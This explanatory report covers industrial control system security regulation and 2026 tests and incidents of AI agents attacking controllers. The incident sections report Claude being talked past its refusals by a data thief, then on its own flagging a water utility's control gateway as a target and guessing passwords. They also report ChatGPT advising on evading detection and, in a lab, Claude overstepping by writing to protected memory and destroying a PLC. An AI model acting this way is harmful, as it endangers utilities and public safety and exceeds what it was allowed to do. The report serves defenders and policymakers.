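IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Following it is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it. A supplier that advertises "IEC 62443 certification" could mean several things.

The standard lists product functions such as checking who a user is, protecting messages from tampering and recording events. A certifier tests the PLC against one of four security levels. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple tools and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers who know control systems, and Level 4 covers those who also have much greater resources and motivation. Choosing a level means predicting the attacker's skill, which is harder if an AI tool can supply the specialist knowledge.

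A second kind of certificate covers a manufacturer's process, including how it designs, codes and tests its products and handles reports of flaws. A company can hold this certificate and still sell a PLC that it designed before adopting that process.

Other parts of the standard cover the plant and its integrators. The owner should run a security programme, divide the network into zones and decide how much protection each zone needs. Certification is less common for working plants than for products. It would be more informative for people who depend on the plants, because a Level 2 controller remains certified even if it is connected directly to the internet with its security functions switched off.

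### Rules for electricity companies and other large operators

The strictest US rules for operators cover the bulk power grid, which is mainly large power stations and high-voltage lines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP) standards, and a federal energy regulator approves them. They are mandatory, and penalties can exceed $1 million per day for each violation.

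NERC CIP sorts systems by how badly their loss could affect the grid. For the two higher categories, companies must control remote access, train staff, record changes to equipment and prepare recovery plans. They must also check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They have another 35 days to install a relevant patch or write a plan for reducing the risk without it, so they can lawfully keep a generator running until its next outage.

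The companies must also address security when they buy equipment, for example by asking suppliers to disclose known vulnerabilities. This puts some pressure on PLC manufacturers, but NERC has no authority over them. Small generating sites have much lighter duties, and local distribution lines are mostly outside the standards. Many of these rules might therefore not apply to the American equivalent of the Ukrainian companies blacked out in 2015.

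The EU's NIS2 directive covers more industries, including energy, health, drinking water and wastewater. It requires operators to manage their security risks, check their suppliers and report significant incidents, with an early warning due within 24 hours. Senior managers can be held responsible for failures. Governments had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, but many missed the deadline.

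NIS2 can also influence which controllers operators buy. The Cyber Resilience Act lets national governments require essential operators to use products that exceed the Act's minimum requirements. However, NIS2 generally applies only to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover. It usually wouldn't cover a village waterworks unless the government chose to include it or one of the directive's exceptions applied.

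### American water systems

Since 2018, US law has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their equipment, including electronic controls, and to prepare emergency plans. Every five years, they confirm to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so. The law does not set minimum security measures, and it does not cover towns as small as Braham.

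In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the agency had created a new requirement without following the legal process for making rules. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The court never decided whether the agency had the authority it claimed.

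The 2026 attacks revived the idea of regulating water utilities' cybersecurity, and on 10 August Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act. The bill would let the EPA order utilities to fix vulnerabilities it finds and would require security evaluations at large utilities, according to Willson (2026), *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*. It would also give the EPA more money for assessments, according to TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*. The bill would settle the legal question that ended the 2023 policy.

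The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Three House Democrats introduced a version on 4 December, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Schiff's office told Willson in August that the senator might try to attach the measure to a larger package before the end of the year.

Supporters of mandatory minimums can point to how simple the attacks were. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official who now works for a lobbying firm, told Willson that the missing protections were "basic cybersecurity controls we've known about for, honestly, decades". Utilities had plenty of free advice during that time, yet attackers still found many exposed controllers in a single month, which suggests that advice alone is not enough.

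The main objection to new rules is cost. Willson puts the number of US drinking water and wastewater providers at 150,000, and most are small, with few staff and customers who notice price rises. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible, called the attacks "frightening" but argued for more resources instead of new rules, saying that utilities "don't know what to ask for".

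CPO Magazine's *CISA* quotes Jim Richberg of the security company Fortinet, who says that small utilities account for 81% of public water systems and 93% of violations of federal drinking water standards. On those figures, a small system has, on average, about three times as many violations as a larger one. A long list of security rules could add to the violations without making the water safer.

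The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a short list of rules would be much cheaper than a full security programme. Congress could start by banning default passwords and unprotected connections between controllers and the internet. Outsiders can detect many exposed controllers by scanning, so the EPA would not need to inspect every pumping station. These rules would still cost money, because a disconnected plant needs staff on site and a secure remote connection needs someone to set it up and maintain it. The smallest towns would therefore probably need public money or shared technical staff to meet a minimum standard.

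An older proposal, backed by the American Water Works Association, would create a body similar to NERC, in which the water industry drafts mandatory standards and the EPA approves them. That might produce more practical rules than the EPA would write alone, but the industry would strongly influence how demanding they were.

### Who is responsible for one controller?

Suppose a small-town waterworks buys a new PLC for its pump in 2028. Who has to protect the PLC depends on the stage of its life and on whether the town is in Europe or North America.

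| Stage | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The manufacturer decides how secure to make it | The manufacturer must meet the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Sale | The buyer can ask for security in the contract | The manufacturer declares that the PLC complies, and sellers check the CE mark |
| Installation | The owner and integrator decide between themselves | Mostly the same |
| Daily use | The owner, with no federal minimum for a small town | The owner, who is probably too small for NIS2, with updates from the manufacturer |
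| Retirement | The owner decides when to replace it | The same, with disposal instructions from the manufacturer |

Installation is the weakest stage in both places, and many of the problems in July began there. A contractor can attach a cellular modem to a well-designed PLC and leave without telling the owner that the controller is now on the internet. CISA has urged integrators as well as owners to take exposed controllers off the internet, but this advice is not binding. A US town could sue the contractor after an attack, although its chances would depend on what the contract said about security.

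European law covers some integrators. A company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects the product's overall security. NIS2 may also cover larger contractors that maintain customers' systems remotely. A small local firm that only connects and configures a standard PLC could easily fall outside both sets of rules.

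There is a similar gap when support ends. A European manufacturer can then stop issuing fixes, while the town can keep running the PLC for as long as the pump works. The manufacturer must have announced the end date in advance, and the PLC should display a notice if that is technically feasible, but a notice is of little use on a controller in a locked cabinet that nobody visits. If the manufacturer goes out of business before support ends, it must warn its users and the authorities before closing, but nobody inherits its duty to fix the controllers.

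## How well do AI agents attack control systems in tests?

The choice of an IEC 62443 security level now depends partly on how much an AI agent can add to an attacker's skill. In 2026, several organisations tried to measure this by having agents attack simulated networks and real controllers.

The results suggest that agents can now move through an industrial network and operate the equipment on it, at least when no defenders are responding. There is less evidence that they can write a new exploit for a PLC without an expert's help, and the best-documented experiment on this used models that are no longer the strongest.

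Some of these tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack and defence safely. Researchers can run the same attack ten times on a range, count the successes and restore everything afterwards, which they could not do at a waterworks that supplies a town.

### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a range called Cooling Tower that focuses on OT. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the IT sections, so the result revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

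Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on an ordinary company network. AISI estimated that people would need about 20 hours for it. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The newer version had the same product name, so a model's test results can go out of date without its name changing.

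Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker may not need a high rate. If each attempt had a 30% chance of working and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the owner, who could then block the attacker's way in.

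The test conditions favoured the model in other ways. It started with access to the network, so it did not have to break in from outside. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI said it therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones as it approached that limit, so it might have succeeded more often with a higher limit.

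### How quickly the models are improving

AISI tracks progress over time with a measure called a time horizon. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of cybersecurity tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, at 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The time horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not yet say whether these two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

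The exact rate is uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the others. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models could do almost all of them. AISI capped these tests at 2.5 million tokens because without the cap the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The figures therefore understate what the models can do with a normal token limit. Similar measurements for software engineering by METR, a research organisation, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, which makes AISI's general picture more believable.

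These results don't show how quickly agents are getting better at attacking industrial equipment. The tasks test individual skills, such as exploiting websites or working out what a program does without its source code. Those skills are useful against a controller, but an agent also has to understand what the controller does. The two Cooling Tower results, both from versions of one model, are too few to show a trend.

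The gap between the best models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, also matters to plant owners. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but nobody can do this once people have downloaded the model. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

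If that gap applied to Cooling Tower, someone might be able to solve it with an open-weight model by the end of 2026. But AISI warned that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far is called Zero Energy. Despite the name, it represents the office IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The published descriptions mention no controllers or physical process, so the results are not direct evidence about attacks on a plant.

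Tests on office networks are still relevant, because attackers often reach a plant's control systems through its office network. The attackers behind the 2015 Ukrainian blackout and Triton both came in that way, and the first Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower. A model that moves easily through office networks would be more likely to reach the control equipment.

AISI worked on the Zero Energy range for five months with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It had stronger security than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberate weak route for the model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*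 (2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours in the headline was the fastest single run, which cost about $50. Even the typical times are short compared with the months that human attackers spent inside the Ukrainian and Saudi networks, although those attackers had to avoid detection and learn how a physical process worked.

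AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools during the attack, which it had not seen on its ranges before. This weakens the common reassurance that AI agents can only repeat techniques they have seen.

A configuration mistake made the test easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they started as attackers who already had a foothold in the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

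Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A small network has fewer weaknesses to exploit, but also less for an attacker to search.

AISI ran the tests without the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. OpenAI gave the public version tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. The results therefore show what the models could do for someone who got around the safeguards, or for an approved user who misused their access.

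### A model factory with real controllers

The consulting company Booz Allen tested models on physical equipment at its laboratory in Virginia. The testbed represented a factory and had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The company arranged them in layers, as in a working factory, with barriers between the office and control zones.

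*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives in Booz Allen's test of attacks on operational technology (OT). For the last objective, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. The testers told the models the boundaries of the network but gave them no engineering documents or advice about industrial equipment.

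This is the strongest published evidence cited here that agents can handle both office computers and control systems. One model identified a protective relay, like those the Kyiv attackers tried to disable, as important for safety. Another tried to change an operator's display, found that nothing had happened because it had edited the wrong version, and then took over the whole screen. Malware with fixed instructions would probably have failed at that point, much as the attackers' code malfunctioned in Saudi Arabia.

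Speed may be the most worrying result for defenders. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer barrier to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. A plant with a security team might have time to notice the first alert but not to work out what it meant. Speed would matter much less at a waterworks with nobody on duty overnight, where even a much slower attack could go unnoticed.

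The models mostly relied on default passwords and on the equipment's own protocols, the same weaknesses that human attackers used in Poland and at American waterworks. They also benefited from how the equipment was connected. A single gateway had trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so breaching that gateway would expose them all.

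Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting on the equipment blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. But the models often found a way around these protections. Delaying an attacker is most useful if someone responds during the delay, and the test did not show how well a trained team would have responded.

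A person also had to approve each step that would have a physical effect. This was a sensible precaution around a robotic arm, but it means the models did not complete the physical part entirely alone. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has an interest in striking results, and it designed both the testbed and the objectives. An independent group could check the findings by repeating the test on equipment that another organisation had configured.

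### Writing an exploit for a real PLC

Default passwords are easy to change, at least in principle. An agent that could write exploits for a controller's own software would be harder to stop, because a strong password does not protect against a flaw that bypasses the login. Forescout tested whether an agent could write such exploits and published the experiment weeks after the summer attacks on water systems.

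The researchers already had a working exploit for one PLC and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. They gave Claude a copy of the second PLC's software and a real unit to test on. Claude had no source code and could not watch the software running inside the device, so it had to learn from how the PLC responded.

Claude soon found a way to crash the PLC, but getting the PLC to run chosen instructions was much harder. Claude followed false leads and analysed irrelevant code. The researchers had to switch to a stronger model, point out where the flaw was and help with the analysis. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "needed the researcher’s help to focus on what to exploit and how".

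Claude eventually succeeded. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of work, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. These figures exclude the earlier stages and the researchers' time. Once the main obstacle was gone, Claude produced two harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes.

The researchers then asked Claude to turn the exploit into a way to keep control of the PLC. While testing one version, Claude wrote to a part of memory it should have left alone and permanently disabled the device, though nobody had asked it to do any damage. A similar mistake in an office might destroy a computer that the owner could replace the same day, but a controller may be running a pump when it fails, and a small utility may not have a spare.

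Forescout conceded that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, while keeping the PLC working. This evidence suggests that AI would have helped an expert little, and that a beginner would have needed more than AI's help.

That conclusion may not hold for newer models. The strongest model in the experiment was Claude Opus 4.6, which was already behind Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in April. The Astra models may not need as much help. They might still struggle, because the hard part of Forescout's task was understanding one unusual device, while a company network contains many familiar products. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would give better evidence than extrapolating from Zero Energy.

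In earlier research, Forescout's specialists worked out how an intruder could use the original exploit against a movable bridge and defeat its safety system. That took a lot of expertise and effort, and Forescout advised most organisations at the time not to make such attacks a top concern. It now advises them to reconsider.

### FrontierCyber and other real products

Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on a larger set of products. Irregular's FrontierCyber test has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, grouped by expected difficulty. A model has to find a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic setup, and Irregular does not plant any flaws.

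GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so people can't reliably predict what AI will find difficult. Anyone who has put off fixing a controller because the flaw looked hard to exploit may therefore be at more risk than they thought.

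Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, yet the model had a perfect record on Zero Energy, which AISI also built to be secure. The two tests probably set different standards. A network can follow good security practice and still contain many ordinary products, any of which might have a flaw. An Elite challenge may consist of a single product that its manufacturer has worked hard to protect. Few PLCs or medical devices would be that well protected.

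GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used database, the engine of a common web browser and an up-to-date phone. Irregular's examples do not include a controller or a medical device, so the model's overall score does not measure how it would do against either.

The other test results described here don't cover medical devices either, and an infusion pump differs from a PLC in ways that could help or hinder an agent. Outsiders usually lack a pump's source code, as with the PLC in Forescout's experiment, and an agent could break the pump through a similar mistake. A pump that checks where its commands and updates come from would be harder to misuse than a controller that accepts commands from anyone. Testing a few pumps in a laboratory, with the manufacturers' cooperation, would be far more informative than drawing analogies from tests on other devices.

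### From a test network to a working plant

An agent that completes Cooling Tower in 30% of attempts may have a different chance of damaging a real plant it is used to attack.

The agent in the test already had access to the network. At a well-run plant, it would first have to get in, perhaps by stealing a password or going through a contractor. The result is therefore less alarming for a large electricity company than for the many utilities with a controller directly on the internet, which an attacker can reach without that first step.

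People at a plant may also try to stop the attack. They could cut off an infected computer, change passwords or run the process by hand. In another of Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra avoided detection 52% of the time, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although its other skills improved much more. If this pattern holds, monitoring may stay useful for longer than defences that rely on attacks being technically difficult.

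But monitoring helps only the plants that have it. For plants without it, tests with no defenders are more realistic. AISI describes its early ranges as small and undefended, and a small-town waterworks could have a network like that. Braham, for example, has two public works employees, who are unlikely to be watching for intruders overnight.

The physical process is the hardest part to reproduce in a test. An agent that controls a PLC can switch a pump off, but causing lasting damage may require the kind of detailed site knowledge that Stuxnet's developers had. The robotic arm in Booz Allen's laboratory shows that a model can produce a physical effect, but not that it can plan a dangerous one and get it past a separate safety system.

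An agent might learn some of this from the plant's own files, as the attackers in the July update to the Iranian advisory probably did. AI models are good at work like interpreting an unfamiliar control program. But the files may leave out problems that only the staff know about, such as a sticking valve or a corroded pipe, and an agent that trusted the drawings would then misjudge how the plant would physically behave.

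On a test range, researchers can reset everything after a mistake and let the agent start again. At a real plant, the process may not return to its previous state, and an error could trigger an automatic shutdown, as happened twice during the Triton attack. An attacker who wants to make a subtle change unnoticed would therefore have good reason not to trust an agent that sometimes breaks the equipment. That risk would matter much less to someone who only wants to stop the water, because a broken controller serves that purpose too.

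More informative tests would vary these conditions one at a time. The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built a testbed for this, called Stormbreaker, which covers power systems and other OT (US Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). Researchers can change the model's instructions, its tools or the network it faces while keeping the rest of the test the same, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario gradually harder until the agent fails.

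Stormbreaker could run the same agent against the same substation with and without an alarm that someone answers. Comparing the two success rates would let an owner measure how much the alarm helps, which a single success rate would not. Utilities can also use the testbed to learn how far they can trust AI to defend their own systems. The department's July 2026 announcement included no results.

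## How have attackers used AI against control systems?

In the two main public cases from 2026, people directed the attacks and AI did much of the technical work. At a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI model identified a possible route to the control systems but could not get into them. In the United States, five federal agencies reported that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. Nobody has reported physical damage in either case.

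### What the attacker wanted in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican public bodies, including the federal tax authority. The attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit Security, an Israeli company, uncovered the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the threat to the control systems of one victim, the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area.

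The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the work, write attack tools and run commands, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data and write reports in Spanish. Across the whole campaign, the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts and the AI executed 5,317 commands, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). The average of about five commands per prompt suggests regular supervision, although Claude could still have worked alone for some long stretches.

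The attacker also set the goal of collecting as many government employees' identities as possible. Claude helped choose victims when the attacker asked it where else to find such data. Gambit found that the attacker had used manual methods to break into several of the organisations (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), so the campaign did not depend on AI at every step.

None of this was related to water. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial equipment and, as far as Dragos could tell, did not plan to attack any.

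### How Claude found the control interface

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information across it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between control systems and the office network. Staff could monitor and control equipment through the gateway's web page.

Claude worked out what the gateway was for, judged it valuable because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target. The attacker had not asked it to look for control systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says Claude did this within hours of the first access to the office network, and that a person would usually need considerably longer.

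An instruction to gather information about a network implicitly includes working out which systems matter, and public writing on security often describes industrial systems as valuable targets. Claude probably applied that knowledge to a product the attacker would not have recognised. This does not mean that Claude formed its own plan to disrupt the water supply, but the result was still serious because a data thief now had a possible route towards the utility's control systems.

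The gateway's web page asked for only one password. Claude studied the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and guesses based on information about the utility, and ran two rounds of automated login attempts. All of them failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere.

Dragos does not explain why the guesses failed. The simplest explanation is that someone at the utility had replaced the default password with one that was hard to guess, but a limit on login attempts could also have stopped them. Both are ordinary precautions, and either could have worked even though the attacker was already inside the office network.

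A correct guess might have given the attacker control of pumps or only a view of some readings, depending on how the utility had set up the gateway. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or could see into the industrial side of the network. On the four levels of evidence, the Monterrey case is therefore a confirmed intrusion into an office network and a failed attempt on a control system, and it does not show that AI can disrupt a water supply.

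### How investigators know what the AI did

Gambit recovered material from servers that the attacker controlled, including long conversations with Claude, which gave investigators a rare view of an attack from the attacker's side. Dragos then analysed more than 350 files, most of them AI-written attack scripts.

Claude wrote all of the main tool, a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, and revised it as parts failed. Another program, for controlling compromised computers remotely, went from a basic version to a fully working one within two days. The techniques in these tools were already public, and Dragos did not consider them sophisticated. Dragos was more concerned that Claude had done days or weeks of programming in hours.

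The conversations are strong evidence of who did what, because they contain both the attacker's requests and Claude's replies. They are less reliable about what happened inside the victims' networks, because a model can be wrong about whether a command worked, and the recovered files would not include anything the attacker did from another computer.

The reported victims have confirmed little. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no recent breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems had been breached. The Monterrey utility did not immediately respond to questions. Gambit also had a reason to seek attention, since it published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos's analysis makes the account of the water utility more credible, but Dragos relied on material Gambit had recovered.

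The two companies also count the victims differently. Gambit lists nine government agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* refers to 11 government organisations and the utility. The difference has little effect on the account of what happened in Monterrey.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Claude did not cooperate at first. The attacker claimed to be doing authorised security testing but also wanted to delete records of the work. Claude replied that "deleting logs and hiding history are red flags", because a legitimate tester would need to document everything. Anthropic said the attacker kept probing until they got past the safeguards, and that Claude still refused some requests later in the campaign.

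Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved, but the attacker had already taken the Mexican agencies' data. Anthropic said it uses such cases to train Claude and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had additional checks that could disrupt misuse.

OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts but said its tools had refused the misuse attempts it had identified. This is hard to reconcile with evidence from Gambit and Dragos, which both found that GPT models had processed victims' data. Gambit said ChatGPT had also advised the attacker on how to move through networks and how likely the operation was to be detected.

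Both accounts could be true if OpenAI identified only some of the requests. Summarising a file in Spanish looks like ordinary office work, and a company may not be able to tell that the file is stolen. Advice on avoiding detection is harder to mistake for something innocent, and OpenAI's published statement does not address that advice.

### The August advisory on Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the NSA and four other US agencies warned of attacks on controllers in industries including water, energy, chemicals, food and manufacturing. The attackers used internet scanning services to find Siemens PLCs that were exposed or poorly protected. They then got in through known vulnerabilities or through passwords that owners had never set properly.

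According to the agencies, the attackers used AI and public information to write scripts that could read and change a controller's data, settings and program. They disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software so that security staff would be less likely to notice them. The agencies do not describe any new vulnerability.

The agencies describe the activity as reconnaissance and capability development. The attackers were refining their methods on particular device models and learning how each site worked, probably to prepare for later disruption. The targeted models include some safety controllers, but the agencies do not report that anyone altered one.

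This is stronger evidence of a threat to control systems than Monterrey, because the attackers got into working controllers and changed data in them. It therefore counts as an intrusion, one of the four levels. But the agencies do not say how many sites the attackers reached or whether any change affected a physical process, and some of the changes may have been harmless tests.

The agencies did not name a suspect. The NSA, the White House and Siemens did not respond to questions (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). An Iranian-affiliated group had been attacking the same kinds of equipment, but anyone searching the internet for exposed controllers would find many of the same devices, so any link to that group or to the July attacks on water systems is unproven.

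News reports have sometimes failed to distinguish clearly between these events. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) discusses the Siemens scripts alongside a reported Iranian attack that shut down a British power plant for four days. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. But the article gives no evidence that the attackers used AI at the power plant, and Mueller said the type of plant was still unknown.

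### What evidence of AI authorship did the agencies publish?

The agencies state as fact that AI generated the scripts, but the main text of the advisory does not include a sample, name the model or explain how they reached this conclusion. In Monterrey, by comparison, investigators could read the attacker's conversations with Claude.

The agencies may have similar evidence that they chose not to release, such as the attackers' files or information from an AI company. If they had only the scripts, the evidence would be weaker, because a script's style doesn't reliably show whether a person or a model wrote it. AI models learn to program from code that people wrote, and people often edit what a model produces.

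It is still reasonable to believe that the attackers used AI, because programmers of all kinds now do. The agencies are less clear about how much of the work it did, referring to both "AI-generated" scripts and "AI-assisted" development. The difference matters because AI may have only saved an experienced engineer time, or it may have written complete scripts for someone who could not otherwise have carried out the attack.

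### How much difference did AI make?

The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to attack industrial equipment. Several specialists agree. Mueller told Axios that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before targeting it. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security testing company Frenos, told Greig that AI had made it quicker to turn a published vulnerability into a working script, even for people who could not have written one themselves.

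Sceptics doubt that AI was the main reason the attacks worked, though they do not deny that the attackers used it. "The underlying failure is rarely the PLC itself," a security executive at Kiteworks said in Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. The executive blamed internet-facing devices, weak authentication and owners who do not know what they have exposed.

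The earlier attacks support the sceptics on how intruders get in, because AI can save an attacker little effort when a controller has no password. The group that attacked Aliquippa in 2023 needed only exposed controllers with default passwords, and nobody has shown that it used AI. SecureWorld reported that the July 2026 attacks on American water systems also mostly targeted exposed controllers.

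After getting in, however, an attacker needs specialist knowledge to carry out the rest of the attack. The Monterrey case is good evidence that AI can supply some of it, because Claude recognised and researched a product the attacker didn't know. The agencies and the sceptics can therefore both be right, because AI adds little when access is already easy but helps more when the equipment is unfamiliar.

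### ZionSiphon and the limits of AI-written malware

Some attackers have overestimated what AI can do for them. In April 2026 the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malware that seemed designed to find Israeli water and desalination plants and tamper with their chlorine levels. Darktrace noted that its sample did not work because of a mistake in the code that checked which country the malware was in.

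Dragos had already examined the malware in March and considered it far more defective than that. In *ZionSiphon*, Dragos malware analyst Jimmy Wylie called it a poor attempt to create industrial malware with a language model. The program looked for software and files that do not exist at desalination plants, and Wylie thought the model had probably guessed at them. Fixing the country check would not have made the malware dangerous. Wylie estimated that a working version would take months of research and probably an intrusion into the target plant.

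Claude did much better in Monterrey, even though both attackers seem to have known little about industrial equipment. One likely reason is that Claude could examine a real network, read the vendor's documentation and see which commands failed. Whoever made ZionSiphon apparently had no plant to test it on, so nothing corrected the model's mistakes. Forescout's laboratory experiment also supports this explanation. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude succeeded in the experiment, where it had a real controller to test on.

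If this is right, the attackers described in the August advisory are more worrying than ZionSiphon's author, because they had access to working controllers and were using it to improve their scripts. They could test a script on any exposed controller instead of buying one, and the controller's owner would suffer the consequences of any mistake.

ZionSiphon also started an argument about what water utilities should prioritize. Dragos says fewer than ten publicly known pieces of malware can threaten industrial control systems, according to CyberScoop's *Dragos*. Wylie argued that utilities have limited time and should spend it on groups that have repeatedly broken into infrastructure, such as the Chinese-backed Volt Typhoon. This is good advice about ZionSiphon, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore AI, since an established group can use the same models and already has the access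 and knowledge that ZionSiphon's author lacked.

### Will more attackers turn to control systems?

Dragos's main concern after Monterrey is that AI could point out industrial equipment to criminals attacking office networks, who far outnumber those attacking control systems. Some may then attack the equipment even though they did not set out to. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, similarly concluded in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that AI widens the pool of people capable of targeting OT.

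Such attacks are uncommon partly because of attackers' limited capability, but also because most criminals want money. Paddy Harrington of the research company Forrester argues in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that organised groups usually see physical harm as bad for business. The Monterrey attacker fits this description, giving up on the gateway after two rounds of guesses and returning to the data. However, a thief could use control of a water plant to demand a ransom, and political groups may want the disruption itself. Katell Thielemann of Gartner, another research company, told TechTarget that AI could now teach any determined group how industrial processes work.

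AI can also help a few people attack many sites. In February 2026, Amazon's researchers reported that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries, according to Claims Journal. Firewalls are not industrial controllers, but the July attacks on water systems showed that large numbers of exposed controllers can also be vulnerable.

There is not yet enough data to tell whether AI has increased the number of attacks on industry. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells industrial security products, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. A higher count for 2026 would not prove that AI was the cause, because the war with Iran also gave attackers a new motive. If inexperienced groups started to succeed against equipment that was not exposed to the internet, that would be better evidence,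 because easy access could not explain it.

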